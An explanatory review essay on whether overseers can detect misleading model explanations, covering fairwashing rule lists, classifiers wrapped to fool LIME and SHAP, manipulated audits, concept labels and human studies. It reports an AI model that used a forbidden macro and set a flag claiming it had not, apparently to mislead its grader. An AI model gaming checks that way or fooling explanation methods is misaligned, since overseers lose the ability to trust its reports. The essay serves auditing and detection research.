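# Can overseers catch a deliberately misleading model explanation from its internal labels?

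## What are a model's internal labels, and who could make them mislead?

Modern AI models turn an input into an answer through millions or billions of small calculations, too many for a person to follow. An explanation method turns part of that calculation into something a person can read. A concept-level explanation uses named human concepts, such as "prior arrests", "bone spur" or "deception", instead of raw inputs or numbers. Its readers are often people who have to decide whether a model is fit for use, such as those at a regulator, hospital or court.

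For an experiment on trust, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020), in *How do I fool you?*, built a model that rates defendants as risky or not risky to release on bail, and a short, misleading list of rules to explain it. The model splits defendants by race, and among African American defendants it rates men who do not pay rent as risky. It has no rule about prior arrests. The list deliberately leaves out race. According to the list, a person charged with a felony is risky if they have missed a court date before and have at least one prior arrest, and a person charged with a misdemeanour, with more than one prior arrest, is risky if they have already been in jail. These are roughly the rules a lawyer would hope to see, so a reviewer who saw only the list might approve the model for judges to use.

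The rules on that list were fitted only to the model's answers. A more ambitious approach is to label what happens inside the model. If some part of the model tracks race and is labeled "race", a reviewer should have a better chance of noticing it. Whether she does depends on where the labels come from and who has influenced them.

### Activations and the names people give them

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer turns one list of numbers into another, and these intermediate numbers are the model's activations. Each position in a list belongs to one neuron (or unit), while a direction is a mixture of many positions in fixed proportions. The activations hold much information about what the model is computing, but *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) points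 out that people can't understand the raw numbers by looking at them. An internal label is a readable name or description that a person or program attaches to a neuron, a direction or another part of the model's internals. Four kinds of label matter here.

A concept activation vector is a direction in a network's activations, found from examples of a concept. To find the one for "striped", an analyst runs photographs of striped things and a batch of random photographs through the network and finds the direction that separates the two sets. The analyst then measures whether moving the activations in that direction raises the network's score for "zebra". Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues introduced the method in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) and used it to show that two widely used image classifiers were sensitive to race and gender, although nobody had trained them on those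 categories.

A concept bottleneck model has named concepts from the start. It first predicts a fixed set of them, then computes its answer from those predictions alone. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues built one in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) that scores ten clinical concepts on a knee x-ray, including bone spurs, and grades the arthritis from those scores. A radiologist who thinks an apparent bone spur is a flaw in the image can overwrite its score and see how the grade changes.

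Researchers can also name the parts of a network that is already trained. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, named each neuron in an image network after the visual concept that best matched the regions where the neuron responded most strongly. A single neuron often helps represent many concepts, so Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few "features" from a very large set. Their largest autoencoder had about 34 million features, with fewer than 300 active at a time on average. Researchers name a feature based on the texts that activate it, and some features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic, had names related to lying and deception.

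Free-text descriptions don't use a fixed list of names. A natural language autoencoder is a pair of language models. One writes a few lines of English about an activation, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from those lines. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activation comes close to the original.

Of the four, only the bottleneck model has to use its labelled parts to reach an answer. The other labels are added afterwards, and the model would run the same way if they were all wrong.

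### Matching a model, describing it and sounding right

An explanation can be judged on its fidelity, plausibility and faithfulness, and a misleading one can score well on the first two. Fidelity is the share of cases in which the explanation gives the same output as the model, plausibility is how convincing people find it, and faithfulness is how far it describes what the model actually computes. Suppose a toy model rates 100 defendants by race alone, and a rule about prior arrests happens to give the same rating for 97 of them. The rule has 97% fidelity. It is also highly plausible, because people expect bail decisions to rest on prior arrests. But it has no faithfulness, because the model never uses arrests. A rule that stated the racial criterion would match the model in all 100 cases and be perfectly faithful, but a lawyer might well find it implausible.

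Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that researchers too often confuse plausibility with faithfulness. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that she believes. They write that an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst case. They also argue that faithfulness can't be tested by asking readers, because people who understood the model well enough to judge an explanation would not need one.

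An explanation can also improve readers' decisions without being accurate. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Its users would soon learn when to follow the model, and their results would improve, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the model reached its answer.

Šekrst and Geld (2026) observe in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a single label may contain enough information to identify the right activation and still be wrong about what that activation does.

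One good way round the difficulty is for experimenters to plant the behaviour themselves. If they deliberately put a bias, a trigger or a hidden objective into a model, they know the right answer without asking a reader or trusting an explanation. Lakkaraju and Bastani did a simple version of this. Their "black box" was a list of readable rules, so they could also show it to people and ask what they thought of it.

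### Who might be deceiving whom

A developer can mislead a reviewer without changing the model, because many different explanations may match the model about equally well and the developer can choose the most flattering one. Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) named this practice in *Fairwashing* and automated it with a program called LaundryML. The program searches for fair rule lists among those that approximate an unfair model, and it found lists that matched the model closely while being considerably less unfair. A developer can also do this without special software. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) gives the example of a bank that lends mostly to one demographic group for no good reason and hides this by choosing a different explanation. In a follow-up, *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021) found that such explanations also held up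 for cases beyond those they were made to explain, and could be used for other models too. They concluded that detection would be difficult in practice.

If a developer only selects which explanations to show, a reviewer can check by running an explanation method herself. That check fails if someone has tampered with the model. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) wrapped a biased classifier so that its decisions on ordinary data stayed biased, while LIME and SHAP, two popular methods for showing which inputs matter, returned innocuous explanations. The developer could do this, and so could an outsider with access to the model. An honest reviewer who then ran either method would get a false explanation.

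The outsider may not need the model if the labels depend on data that someone else supplies. A concept activation vector is only as good as its example pictures, and Kim and colleagues warn that even a random set of pictures will produce one. They guard against this by recomputing the vector, typically 500 times with fresh random counterexamples, and discarding concepts whose results are inconsistent. This removes meaningless concepts, but a coherent set of wrong pictures, chosen to make the label wrong, would presumably pass.

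The model itself might also make its labels mislead. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe an episode from the training of Claude Mythos Preview, a later Anthropic model, in which it was told to complete a task without macros, a kind of programming shorthand. It used one anyway, and near the top of its script it set a variable reading "No_macro_used=True". The model gave no reason for this in its written output, but the natural language autoencoder's text described the variable as a trick to mislead whoever was grading the work. If that text is right, the model's output was deceptive and its internal labels revealed the deception, as overseers would hope. It would be much harder to catch a model whose activations led to reassuring labels while it deceived, but this episode is not evidence that any model has done so.

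A feature labeled "deception" might respond to a spy novel, so its activation doesn't necessarily mean the model is lying. Templeton and colleagues caution that knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different things.

### Labels that are wrong by accident

Many labels are wrong without anyone intending to mislead. Bau and colleagues showed people the image patches that most strongly activated a neuron and asked whether the automatic label described them. People accepted 37% of the labels in the network's first layer and 71% in its last convolutional layer. For human-written labels of the same neurons, they accepted 82% and 91%.

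*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) found that the concepts these models learned did not correspond to anything meaningful in the input. *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) notes a known weakness called leakage, in which unwanted information passes through the bottleneck. A score labeled "bone spur" may then carry information besides whether there is a bone spur. Free-text descriptions can also contain made-up details. Given a passage about Korean historical records, the autoencoder of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues named a particular chronicle that the passage did not include.

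An explanation is misleading if it leads its reader to a judgment of the model that she would reject if she saw how the model works. Nobody has to intend this, and an accidental error can mislead as badly as a lie. But nobody chooses where accidental errors occur, and some are absurd enough to notice at a glance, while a deceiver can choose where to put a falsehood and has good reason to make it sound sensible. Even if people are good at spotting natural errors, that is weak evidence that they would spot planted ones.

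### What there is to catch, and how to count it

An overseer trying to "catch" something may face any of three tasks. In one, the explanation is honest but the model has a planted behaviour, and she has to use the explanation to find it.

She may instead have to notice that a particular label is false, for example, when the model reports no striped chest on a bird that plainly has one. Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, set up a similar task in which some participants could correct the concepts a model had detected in emails or bird photographs. The errors were the model's own rather than planted to deceive.

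The bail reviewer had to notice that a whole explanation had been made to mislead, and she had no photograph to check it against. Each rule in her list could match the model's decisions most of the time, and she should have been alarmed by something missing.

Skill at one of these may not carry over to the others, and may even hurt. For example, a false label will fool a reader who finds biases quickly by trusting the labels.

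Two numbers describe how well a reviewer detects doctored explanations. The hit rate is the share of doctored explanations that she flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of honest ones that she flags. Both are needed because a reviewer who flags everything has a perfect hit rate but hasn't separated the doctored explanations from the honest ones. Suppose she reviews 100 explanations, 20 of them doctored. If she flags 15 of the doctored ones and 40 of the 80 honest ones, her hit rate is 75% and her false alarm rate is 50%, so 40 of her 55 warnings are wrong.

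Chance level is the score expected from guessing. For a choice between two equally likely answers, it is 50%. A reviewer whose hit rate equals her false alarm rate is also at chance, whatever the two rates are. Accuracy alone can hide chance-level performance. If 80 of 100 explanations are honest, a reviewer who calls them all honest is right 80 times but catches none of the misleading ones.

Many studies of explanations measure trust rather than whether people can detect a misleading explanation. Lakkaraju and Bastani asked each participant whether, given the explanation, they would trust the model enough to deploy it. This is a sensible way to measure an explanation's effect on its reader, but it doesn't show whether the reader detected a deception. A person who objects to any algorithm in a courtroom will say no every time, even without noticing that an explanation is doctored. Another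 may suspect a trick and still say yes because the rules look better than what judges do now. Low trust in doctored explanations suggests detection only if the same people trust honest explanations of sound models.

Readers' confidence is also a poor guide to whether they are right. Kim and colleagues showed 50 people saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that matter to an image classifier, and asked whether the classifier relied more on the picture or on a caption written across it. People answered correctly 52% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%, and they were about as likely to be very confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

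## How can an explanation agree with a model and still hide what it uses?

Lakkaraju and Bastani's misleading bail rules left out race and gender but still agreed with the model in 98.2% of held-out cases. Another list of rules, which included both, agreed in 98.9%. A reviewer who judged the lists by this agreement, called fidelity, would have had little reason to prefer one over the other. A misleading explanation can achieve such high fidelity by replacing a forbidden feature with a permitted one that correlates with it, or by getting only a few well-chosen cases wrong.

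### A permitted feature in place of a forbidden one

An explanation can replace a forbidden feature with a permitted one and still match the model perfectly, as Lakkaraju and Bastani prove in their Theorem 3.1. Suppose each person has two numbers, x₁, which the reviewer permits the model to use, and x₂, which she forbids. The two are equal for everyone in the data. The model answers "yes" whenever x₂ is zero or more and never uses x₁. The explanation answers "yes" whenever x₁ is zero or more. The two rules therefore agree about every person in the data, and the explanation has 100% fidelity. The reviewer sees only the permitted feature and finds no disagreement to investigate.

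Real features are rarely identical, so a second theorem covers the approximate case. An explanation that looks acceptable and matches well enough exists whenever

L + 2ε_R + ε_A ≤ ε₊

Here L is the share of cases in which the best readable explanation, allowed to mention any feature, disagrees with the model. ε_R is how often the best model without forbidden features disagrees with the real one, so it is small when the other features are enough to work out the forbidden ones. ε_A is the extra disagreement from keeping forbidden features out of an explanation of that substitute model, and ε₊ is the most disagreement the reviewer will accept. If L is 2%, ε_R is 3% and ε_A is 1%, the left side comes to 9%, so a reviewer who accepts 90% fidelity (ε₊ = 10%) can be given an explanation that leaves out race for a model that uses it. Lakkaraju and Bastani mention zip codes as a feature from which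 race can be reconstructed.

An explanation that matches all of a model's decisions can hide the model's reason for them, but not their effect on different groups. For example, a lender's model might reject everyone in one ethnic group, all of whom live in a district where nobody else lives. The explanation "reject people from that district" has perfect fidelity and doesn't mention ethnicity. But it rejects the same people, so a reviewer who counts its rejections by group will see the disparity. To hide the disparity too, the explanation has to disagree with the model on some cases.

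### How few wrong answers it takes

If a model approves 30 of the 50 people in group A (60%) and 10 of the 50 in group B (20%), the gap in approval rates is 0.40. Most research on fairwashing measures unfairness by this gap. A model with no gap is fair in the sense of "demographic parity".

Suppose an explanation denies four people in A whom the model approved, approves four in B whom the model denied, and agrees with the model about everyone else. It disagrees with the model on only 8 of 100 cases, so its fidelity is 92%. But it approves 26 people in A (52%) and 14 in B (28%), a gap of 0.24, which is two fifths smaller than the model's.

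The smallest number of answers that must change is the amount of the gap to be hidden times the size of the smaller group, here 0.16 × 50 = 8. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* for a company that alters its model's answers during an audit, and the same counting applies to an explanation. Hiding a gap therefore takes the fewest changes when one group is small. If B had 10 members and A had 90, each changed answer in B would move that group's approval rate by ten percentage points, and two changes would hide the same 0.16. Fidelity would still be 98%, so a high fidelity score is least reassuring about how a model treats a small minority.

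### Searching for a fair-looking rule list

Nobody has to pick the wrong answers by hand. LaundryML, the program in the 2019 paper by Aïvodji and colleagues, starts from a "suing group" of people who have complained and want an explanation. It takes the model's answers for those people and searches for rule lists, which are short series of if-then rules applied in order, that make this quantity as small as possible:

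objective = (1 − β) × misc + β × unfairness + λ × K

Misc is the share of people for whom the list and the model disagree, or 1 minus the fidelity. Unfairness is the gap between the two groups in the list's rate of positive answers. K is the number of rules, and λ is a penalty for each rule, which keeps the list short enough to read. The weight β runs from 0 to 1 and sets how much fidelity the search trades for a smaller gap.

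Suppose one five-rule list disagrees with the model on 5% of people and shows a gap of 0.13, while another disagrees on 9% and shows a gap of 0.06. With λ at 0.005 and β at 0.1, the first list, which looks more faithful, gets the lower and therefore better score, 0.083 against 0.112. If β is raised to 0.5 and the model stays the same, the second list, which looks fairer, gets the better score, 0.100 against 0.115.

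Aïvodji and colleagues tried this on two random forests, models that combine the votes of many decision trees. They generated 50 lists at each of several settings, kept those with at most half the model's unfairness, and chose the one with the highest fidelity. For a model that predicts whether people in US census data earn over $50,000, the gap between men and women was 0.13 in the model and 0.058 in the explanation, which had a fidelity of 90.8%. For a model that predicts reoffending in Florida, the racial gap was 0.17 in the model and 0.080 in the explanation, which had a fidelity of only 74.8%. An auditing tool ranked gender as the second most influential feature in the income model and the least influential in its explanation.

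The rule list disagreed with the model on 25% of the cases, and a careful reviewer might well reject it for that. But laundering doesn't account for most of the disagreement. By the counting rule above, hiding 0.09 of a gap requires changing at most 4.5% of the answers. The rest presumably comes from how badly a short rule list imitates a random forest, and an honest short list would have the same problem.

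LaundryML can also justify a single decision, in which case it searches only over people similar to the one who complained. For 2,634 women with unfavourable predictions, the gap among similar people exceeded 0.05. With β at 0.9, LaundryML found a list for each of these women that gave her the same prediction as the model and showed no gap.

### New people and new models

An explanation that a company tailors to the people who complained might fail for anyone else. In 2019 Aïvodji and colleagues found a hint of this: fidelity tended to be slightly lower for people outside the suing group. If the explanation does fail for others, an auditor could catch laundering by testing it on a fresh sample.

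In Aïvodji and colleagues' 2021 follow-up, an auditor who relied on drops in fidelity would have missed most of the misleading explanations, though some did lose a good deal of fidelity. The study covered four data sets, four kinds of model, three kinds of explanation and four definitions of unfairness. Logistic regression explanations, which use a weighted sum of features, could show less than half of the model's unfairness while keeping fidelity above 92% on income, 96% on bank marketing, 81% on reoffending and 90% on credit default. Explanations built with no fairness constraint had similar fidelity. The balance of fidelity and unfairness was also similar for people whose data had not been used to fit the explanations.

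A company could also often reuse an old laundered explanation after updating its model. In one test on the income data, a laundered explanation matched the neural network it was made for in 95% of cases, and matched three other kinds of model trained for the same task in 93% to 95%. Explanations sometimes failed to transfer under the fairness limit that the researchers had set.

Aïvodji and colleagues then asked how much room a dishonest company has. They computed the lowest and highest unfairness shown by any explanation above a chosen fidelity. The range was wider for the income data than for the reoffending data, which fits the finding that laundering was easier with the income data. Knowing this range before an audit is useful because it shows how much opportunity there is for laundering, but it doesn't show whether a particular explanation was laundered.

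### Why artificial questions can give false answers

A reviewer who suspects a stand-in could test the model on cases where the two features don't match, such as a person of one race with a zip code typical of another. LIME and SHAP do something similar, without access to the model's internals. Both make many altered copies of a real case, run the model on them, and fit a simple formula to the outputs that gives each feature a weight.

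Many of the altered copies don't resemble any real person. Slack and colleagues, in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, compared real records from COMPAS, a data set on defendants in Florida, with LIME's altered copies and found that the two were easy to tell apart. A model can therefore treat the copies differently from real people. The explanation then describes how the model treats the copies, which may have nothing to do with how it treats people. Volkswagen cheated emissions tests in the same way, by building cars that detected test conditions and ran cleanly only then.

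Slack and colleagues tested models that decided by race alone on two data sets and by gender alone on a third. After they tampered with the models, LIME ranked an irrelevant feature first for every held-out case in the two race data sets and for 91% of cases in the third. SHAP did so for 84% to 100% of cases, depending on the data set, but it was harder to fool when there were two decoy features. Models built to fool LIME made the same decisions as the biased originals on all real cases, while those built to fool SHAP agreed with the originals in only 75% to 91% of cases.

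Tampering aimed at LIME did not work against SHAP, so using both might help. In *SHLIME*, Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025) repeated the COMPAS experiment with nearly identical results, then multiplied the two methods' scores. The combined score got worse more gradually as the tampering became more accurate. But they tested only tampering designed against LIME or SHAP separately, and a developer who knew about the combined score would design tampering against it.

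Another remedy avoids artificial cases. *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (2025) introduces AXE, which scores an explanation by how well the features it ranks as important predict the model's answers on an actual data set. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) applies AXE to a replication of the attack by Slack and colleagues, and the correct explanation always scored better than the misleading ones. (A "Rashomon set" is a group of models that perform about equally well.) This is a good result, but the test favoured AXE because the decoys in the original race experiments had no correlation with race and so predicted the model's answers poorly. If the decoy were a perfect stand-in for race, as in Theorem 3.1, it would predict the model's answers exactly as well as race does, and AXE could not separate them.

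### Comparing the errors in each group

Since high overall fidelity proves little, Aïvodji and colleagues suggested in 2021 that laundered explanations might match the model poorly for particular subgroups. In *Washing The Unwashable* (2022), Shahin Shamsabadi, Yaghini and colleagues turned a similar idea into a test called FRAUD-Detect. Without access to the model, the test uses the complainants' data, the decisions they received and the explanation's answers for the same people.

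The table covers the same 100 people as above. The model approves 30 in group A and 10 in group B. The honest explanation is a simplification that makes mistakes at the same rate in both groups. The other two rows both show a gap of 0.24. They are the explanation with eight disagreements and the same explanation with some ordinary errors added.

| Explanation | Gap shown | Fidelity | Denies people the model approved (A, B) | Approves people the model denied (A, B) |
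|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.32 | 90% | 10%, 10% | 10%, 10% |
| Laundered | 0.24 | 92% | 13%, 0% | 0%, 10% |
| Laundered, with ordinary errors | 0.24 | 88% | 17%, 10% | 5%, 12.5% |

The laundered explanation without ordinary errors has higher fidelity than the honest one, but all its errors in group A are denials and all its errors in group B are approvals. The errors have to go in opposite directions to close the gap between the groups.

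FRAUD-Detect measures the lopsidedness. For each group it takes four shares: among people the model approved, the shares that the explanation approves and denies, and the same two shares among people the model denied. It then compares the groups with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of proportions is from another:

C_KL = sum of p_A × log(p_A / p_B) over the four shares

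where p_A is a share in group A and p_B the same share in group B. The result is zero if the groups have identical shares and grows as they differ. For the honest explanation in the table it is 0. For the laundered one with ordinary errors it is about 0.05, using natural logarithms. For the other it is infinite, since one kind of error occurs in one group and never in the other, and with real data an auditor would have to adjust for such zeros. If the result exceeds a threshold chosen in advance, the auditor treats the explanation as fairwashed.

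The honest explanation also shows a smaller gap than the model, 0.32 instead of 0.40. Shahin Shamsabadi and colleagues prove that this always happens when an explanation is imperfect and its errors are even across groups. The gap shrinks by the model's gap times the sum of the two error rates, here 0.40 × (0.10 + 0.10) = 0.08. An auditor therefore can't assume an explanation is fraudulent because it looks fairer than its model, so the test uses the pattern of errors instead of the size of the gap.

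In experiments on three data sets, the statistic rose as the laundering became more severe. When a decision tree was used to explain a random forest trained on the COMPAS data, halving the gap shown by the explanation quadrupled the statistic. The researchers also considered a company that knows about the test and seeks the fairest explanation that will pass it. For one COMPAS model with a gap of 0.214, the company could show a gap of zero without being detected if the threshold was 0.2. If the threshold was 0.1, the smallest gap it could show without being detected was 0.107.

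So the paper's claim that its detector is robust to an informed adversary depends heavily on the threshold, and even the stricter setting let the company hide half of the disparity. A still lower threshold would let the company hide less, but it would also fail a larger number of honest explanations. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) points out that some difference in fidelity between groups is inevitable whenever an explanation is imperfect. For example, a simple explanation may fit a large group better than a small one because it was fitted to more examples from the large group. An auditor needs to know how often that happens before she can treat a high value as evidence of deceit.

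The test also covers only yes-or-no decisions, two groups and gaps in approval rates. It can't detect a stand-in that always agrees with the model, because there are no errors to compare. An auditor who has everyone's group and the decision each person received can work out the model's gap without an explanation. FRAUD-Detect adds evidence about whether someone built the explanation to conceal that gap.

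### If the company controls the evidence

Counting decisions by group works only if the decisions are genuine and the people are representative. Much recent work on detection deals with companies that tamper with the decisions or with the selection of people.

Lafargue, Laurindo Monteiro and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness*, study how a company could give its auditor a sample chosen to look fair. A common legal standard requires the approval rate of the worse-treated group to be at least 80% of the other group's. The researchers built samples that moved this ratio towards compliance while staying as close as possible to the full data. They then ran several statistical tests of whether each sample could plausibly be a random draw, and some manipulated samples passed every test. The tests also require a supervisor who can see the company's full data set, which an ordinary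 auditor can't.

A company can instead falsify the model's answers when it knows that an auditor is asking. In a balanced audit of 400 people, Godinot and colleagues calculate, two false answers are enough to hide a gap of 0.01. One defence is for the auditor to include cases whose true answers she already knows, perhaps because she put them to the company's public service earlier. If the company falsifies m of n answers and the auditor has k known cases, her chance of catching at least one lie is

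1 − (1 − q × m/n)^k

where q is the chance that the company can't recognise a known case. With 8 false answers in 100, ten known cases and q equal to 1, that is 57%. Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025), in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, similarly find that auditors can use what they already know about the right answers to detect manipulation, provided the company doesn't know exactly what they know.

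Godinot and colleagues strengthen this defence by concealing which cases the audit will use. The company must commit to answers for a much larger pool, and a cryptographic method lets the auditor retrieve some of them without revealing which. The company must then falsify answers across the whole pool, which gives the auditor more lies to find. If a company hid half of a COMPAS model's racial gap of 0.164, an auditor with 50 known cases would expose the fraud 68% of the time in an ordinary audit and 90% in the concealed one. With five known cases, the figures are 11% and 21%.

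Hidden gaps are still hard to detect when a group is small. In a data set of social media posts used to study hate speech, the smaller language group made up about 8% of the pool, and the model's gap was only 0.008. When half of that gap was hidden, even an auditor with 50 known cases had a 1.5% chance of detecting it in an ordinary audit and a 2.8% chance in the concealed audit.

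## Do people notice when the explanation they are shown was made to mislead?

People mostly don't notice, but the experiments rarely asked them to look for deception. Participants said whether they trusted a model or believed its answer, and nobody warned them that the explanation might be doctored. The results therefore don't show how often an auditor who expects a misleading explanation would catch one.

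### Law students and the bail model

Lakkaraju and Bastani recruited 47 law students who said they knew something about how judges decide on bail. They asked the students which of 37 facts about a defendant a model should and should not use. The students objected most to race and gender, and most wanted the model to consider earlier spells in jail and missed court dates. The researchers then built a model that used race and gender and ignored the two features the students most wanted. They wrote three explanations of the model, which differed in which of these features they mentioned.

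Each of 41 students saw either the model itself or one of the explanations, picked at random, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What the students saw | Fidelity | Trusted the model | Likely count | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 100% | 9.1% | 1 of 11 | 0–41% |
| Explanation with race, gender and the approved features | 98.9% | 10% | 1 of 10 | 0–45% |
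| Explanation with none of these features | 97.3% | 70% | 7 of 10 | 35–93% |
| Explanation with the approved features only | 98.2% | 88% | 8 of 9 | 52–100% |

Lakkaraju and Bastani report only percentages, so the counts in the table are the whole numbers that fit those percentages best. They add up to 40, although 41 people took part. The last column gives the range of underlying trust rates that could easily have produced each count.

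With about ten readers per group, these ranges are very wide. Even so, a split like 1 of 11 against 8 of 9 would occur by chance less than once in 1,000 tries, so the misleading explanation almost certainly raised trust. The evidence that the approved features added to the effect of hiding race and gender is much weaker, because chance alone would produce a gap like the one between 7 of 10 and 8 of 9 more than half the time. The paper's headline figure, that experts were 9.8 times more likely to trust the model after seeing the misleading explanation, is also sensitive to small changes. Only one person trusted the real model, and if a second had, the figure would have been 4.9.

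The students' reasons were mostly about whether race and gender appeared in the explanations they saw. So the students who rejected the model after seeing race in its explanation believed that explanation, just as other students believed the doctored versions. Nobody had asked the students to look for deception, but the researchers had told everyone that the explanations showed correlations and not causes. This hinted that something else might lie behind the rules, but it doesn't seem to have helped.

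The other six students could explore the model with an interactive program. They could ask, for example, how the model treated defendants of different races, and the program would show the rules for each race. Only one of the six trusted the model. This is encouraging, but with so few people, the true share who would trust it could be anywhere from almost zero to 64%. The program also gave truthful answers, and a company that doctors its explanations might doctor the program too.

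### Wrong answers with matching reasons

The law students had nothing to check the bail rules against. Schneider, Meske and Vlachos (2020), in *Deceptive AI Explanations*, tested deceptive explanations that readers could check. Their model classified film reviews as positive or negative and highlighted the words that counted towards its answer. The deceptive version reversed the answer and highlighted the words that would have supported the reversed one. One reviewer called a film enjoyable and praised most of it but complained about a miscast actor, and the deceptive version labelled the review negative.

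After the researchers excluded people who rushed or always gave the same answer, 140 participants remained. Each rated 25 reviews, giving 3,500 ratings in all, on a scale from 1 to 5 for how far they agreed that the classification was correct. The average was 3.74 for honest versions and 3.58 for reversed ones. That difference is small given that the whole review was on the screen and anyone who read it could usually have told whether the writer liked the film. Schneider and colleagues don't report how often individuals were fooled. They also had no group that saw the classifications without highlights, so it's unclear whether the highlights persuaded people or many people didn't read the reviews.

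Schneider and colleagues conclude that most people may often be fooled by deceptive explanations, but that people can detect them collectively. The difference in averages was larger than chance would easily explain (p = 0.008), so the answers contained a little information. But the researchers found this difference by comparing thousands of ratings when they already knew which explanations were deceptive. No group of readers identified a particular explanation as deceptive. Whether an overseer could get a useful warning by pooling many reviewers' answers depends on how often the reviewers make the same mistakes.

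The paper also proves two results about when detection is possible. One is that some lies can't be detected from answers and explanations alone. If a system always calls cats dogs and dogs cats, and gives matching reasons, a person who doesn't know what a cat is can't detect the lie. She needs some knowledge of the domain, which the participants who read film reviews had but apparently used little.

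The other result concerns an explanation that hides a feature by giving it no weight. A reviewer can expose this by finding two cases that differ only in that feature but get different answers. For example, if two job applications differ only in the applicant's gender and the model accepts only one, then gender must affect the decision. Real data may not contain such a pair, and it can't if a permitted feature always changes together with the forbidden one, as in Theorem 3.1.

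Schneider and colleagues also tested subtler tampering, but only on detection programs. They set the weight of certain words to zero, or multiplied each word's weight by a random amount. Programs trained on labelled examples of honest and deceptive explanations rarely exceeded 60% accuracy when the tampering was slight, where guessing would give 50%, but exceeded 90% when it was heavy. Hiding a few important words was easier to detect than hiding many unimportant ones. An auditor would seldom have known deceptive explanations to train such a program on, but the researchers also had some success without them. They trained 35 substitute models on the reported answers and checked whether the explanations looked unusual compared with the substitutes' explanations.

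Written arguments might be more persuasive than highlighted words. In *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing Than Honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), 1,192 people each rated 20 news headlines or trivia statements from "definitely false" (1) to "definitely true" (5). After rating each statement, they saw an AI's verdict on it and could revise their rating. About half the verdicts were wrong. Some people saw only the verdict, while others also saw a reason written by GPT-3, a 2020 language model that is now long out of date. For a made-up headline about an "Abort-a-Palooza" announced by Planned Parenthood, the deceptive reason described a nationwide bus tour that would stop in Raleigh.

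*Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025), the published version, covers the 589 people who rated headlines. A wrong verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding a deceptive reason increased the rise by another 0.32 points and the drop by another 0.72. The verdict therefore accounted for most of the change in belief, and the reason increased its effect by a little over 40%.

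Danry and colleagues also found that people changed their ratings more after deceptive explanations than after honest ones. They suggest this may be because false claims are more novel or emotional. It may also be because deceptive explanations had more room to change the ratings. If someone already thinks, correctly, that a headline is probably true, an honest explanation can't raise her rating much, but a deceptive one can lower it a lot. The result therefore doesn't show that a lie is more convincing than the truth to someone with no opinion. The explanations were also about news, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would notice a false account of how a model works.

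Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026), in *When AI Persuades*, ran a similar test with a newer model, Llama 3.3 70B. They showed 205 people 40 exam-style questions, each with an AI's answer and a short explanation, and asked how much they trusted the answer on a scale from 1 to 7. Thirty of the 40 answers were wrong. About 65% of the time, people said their rating depended on the explanation. In those cases, average trust was 4.53 for wrong answers and 4.59 for right ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The study measured trust, whereas the GPT-3 study measured changes in belief, so it isn't a strict replication. Fan and colleagues also discarded the least convincing explanations beforehand, as a real deceiver presumably would. Still, their result suggests that the earlier finding was not specific to GPT-3.

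### Skimming and irrelevant detail

People can't notice a flaw in an explanation they don't read. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) asked people to predict which university students would drop out, first on their own and then with an AI's suggestion. In one of the AI's explanations, the researchers hid an instruction to choose the wrong option. Among people who had already passed an ordinary attention check, 87% missed it. Participants spent less than five seconds on the explanation in 44.8% of all cases.

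The 87% probably overstates the problem. The instruction was in the easiest task, where the AI agreed with everybody's first choice, and the researchers admit that they hid it too well. Skimming was also a sensible way to do the task, since people who decided quickly were no less accurate than those who took their time. But skimming is a poor way to catch a doctored explanation, and people skimmed most when the AI agreed with them, taking only about half as long over their final decision as when it disagreed. A misleading explanation that confirms what a reviewer already believes may therefore get the least scrutiny. The doctored bail rules were of this kind, because Lakkaraju and Bastani built them from what the law students wanted.

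A developer may be able to mislead readers who skim without telling them anything false. In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) built a model that predicted that every Black man would fail the US bar exam and that everyone else would pass. It was right 93.7% of the time. A model that predicted a pass for everyone would have been right 94.8% of the time, so the first figure sounds more impressive than it is.

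Eighty-three people each judged whether eight candidates would pass an exam. One group saw only the candidate's details, the model's prediction and a line about who had developed the model. A second group also saw statistics on the model's accuracy. A third group saw all of this plus charts of the candidate's scores and short profiles of similar candidates. All the information was correct, but the profiles gave the similar candidates' real exam results instead of the model's predictions. This made it harder to see that the model predicted that every Black man would fail.

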